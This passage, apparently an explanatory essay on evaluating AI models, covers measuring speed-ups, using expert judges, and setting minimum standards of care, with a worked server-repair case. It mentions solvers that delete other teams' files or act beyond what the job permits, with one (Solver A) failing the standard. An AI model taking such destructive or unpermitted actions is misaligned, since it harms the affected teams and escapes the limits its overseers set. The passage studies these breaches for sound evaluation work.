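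Measuring speed on a fixed task also misses changes in what people choose to do. METR distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in the value of the work, and warns that the three can differ greatly. For example, an engineer spends 30 hours a week investigating faults and 10 writing tests. An AI assistant makes the tests ten times faster to write but doesn't help with the faults. The old week's work now takes 31 hours, a speed-up of 1.3. If the engineer then spends 20 hours on each activity, that week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5. The extra tests may be worth very little, so neither number measures the gain in the value of the engineer's work.

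Experts who use AI assistance are also a weaker standard for judging whether a model's decisions are acceptable, because they may adopt the model's mistakes. If an engineer asks a model whether backups are safe to delete and accepts a wrong answer, the mistake will look like accepted practice when an evaluator compares the model with that engineer. The standard for such decisions should come from experts who decided before seeing any model's advice.

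### Experts as judges

People can often judge work that they couldn't have produced. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as contestants' solutions. Epoch AI recommends using other professions' existing ways of judging work, such as submitting AI-written articles to law reviews. Nobody designed these criteria to make a particular model look good or bad.

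The Olympiad is an especially favourable case because a judge can usually follow a proof more easily than find one. A research plan is harder to judge because a specialist may not know whether it would work until somebody carries it out. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by running the experiments and scoring the results. Evaluators should do the same where possible, and use judges for qualities that the results don't show, such as whether a solver stayed within its permissions.

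In the server case, having judges assess Solver C would be fairer than measuring resemblance. They could see that extending the disk first was safe and saved eight minutes. They could also credit a model for looking for the cause of the full disk.

However, models can produce work much faster than people can read and judge it. Using models as judges instead is risky, since they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests. It is sensible for experts to judge a random sample of ordinary cases and every case that could cause serious harm.

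Experts' time also determines whether a partly acceptable answer is useful. If an employee needs ten hours to do a task, but only three to check a model's attempt and five to repair it, the model saves two hours. If the repairs take eight hours, the employee would have finished sooner without the model. Evaluators who use expert judges should therefore record how long the checking and repairs take, as well as the score.

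### Expert practice as a minimum standard of care

A recorded baseline can also supply a minimum standard: a short list of precautions that every solver must take, whatever method it uses. For the server case, the list might read:

- Find out who owns any files before deleting them.
- Do nothing that the job doesn't permit, even if the software allows it.
- Test the database after the repair.
- Tell anyone whose files or services the repair affects.

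Solvers B and C could both meet this standard, even though they worked in different orders. Solver A fails it no matter how quickly the database recovers. As with vetoes, the evaluator reports each breach separately from the score. Unlike an expert's score, the standard stays useful once a model is faster or more accurate than the experts, because the other team still needs its backups.

Expert practice should set only the lower limit, since some precautions cost a model much less than they cost a person. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth taking if

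$$\text{cost of the precaution} < \text{chance of harm} \times \text{cost of the harm}$$

This applies only to choices the solver has permission to make. Suppose the backups belong to the engineer's own team, the disk can't be extended, and each minute without the database costs $100. Deleting the backups has a 5% chance of destroying the only copy, which would cost $20,000, so the expected loss is $1,000. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to look for a second copy could reasonably skip the search, because it would cost $1,500. But if a model can search in 30 seconds, the search costs $50, and skipping it would be careless.

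The evaluator therefore can't copy the standard from the recordings. Experts should explain what each precaution is for and which ones they skip only for lack of time. The evaluator can then identify which of the skipped precautions a model would have time to take, add them to the recorded ones, and have the experts review the full list. The experts should repeat the review as models become faster or gain new permissions.

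The number of cases matters as well as the rate of breaches. Suppose 100 engineers each handle 50 incidents a year and wrongly delete another team's files in 2% of them, for a total of 100 wrongful deletions a year. A model that makes the same mistake in 0.5% of incidents would cause 25 a year if it replaced the engineers and handled all 5,000 incidents. If the company kept its engineers and used the model for 5,000 additional incidents, the total would rise to 125, even though the model's error rate is a quarter of the engineers'.
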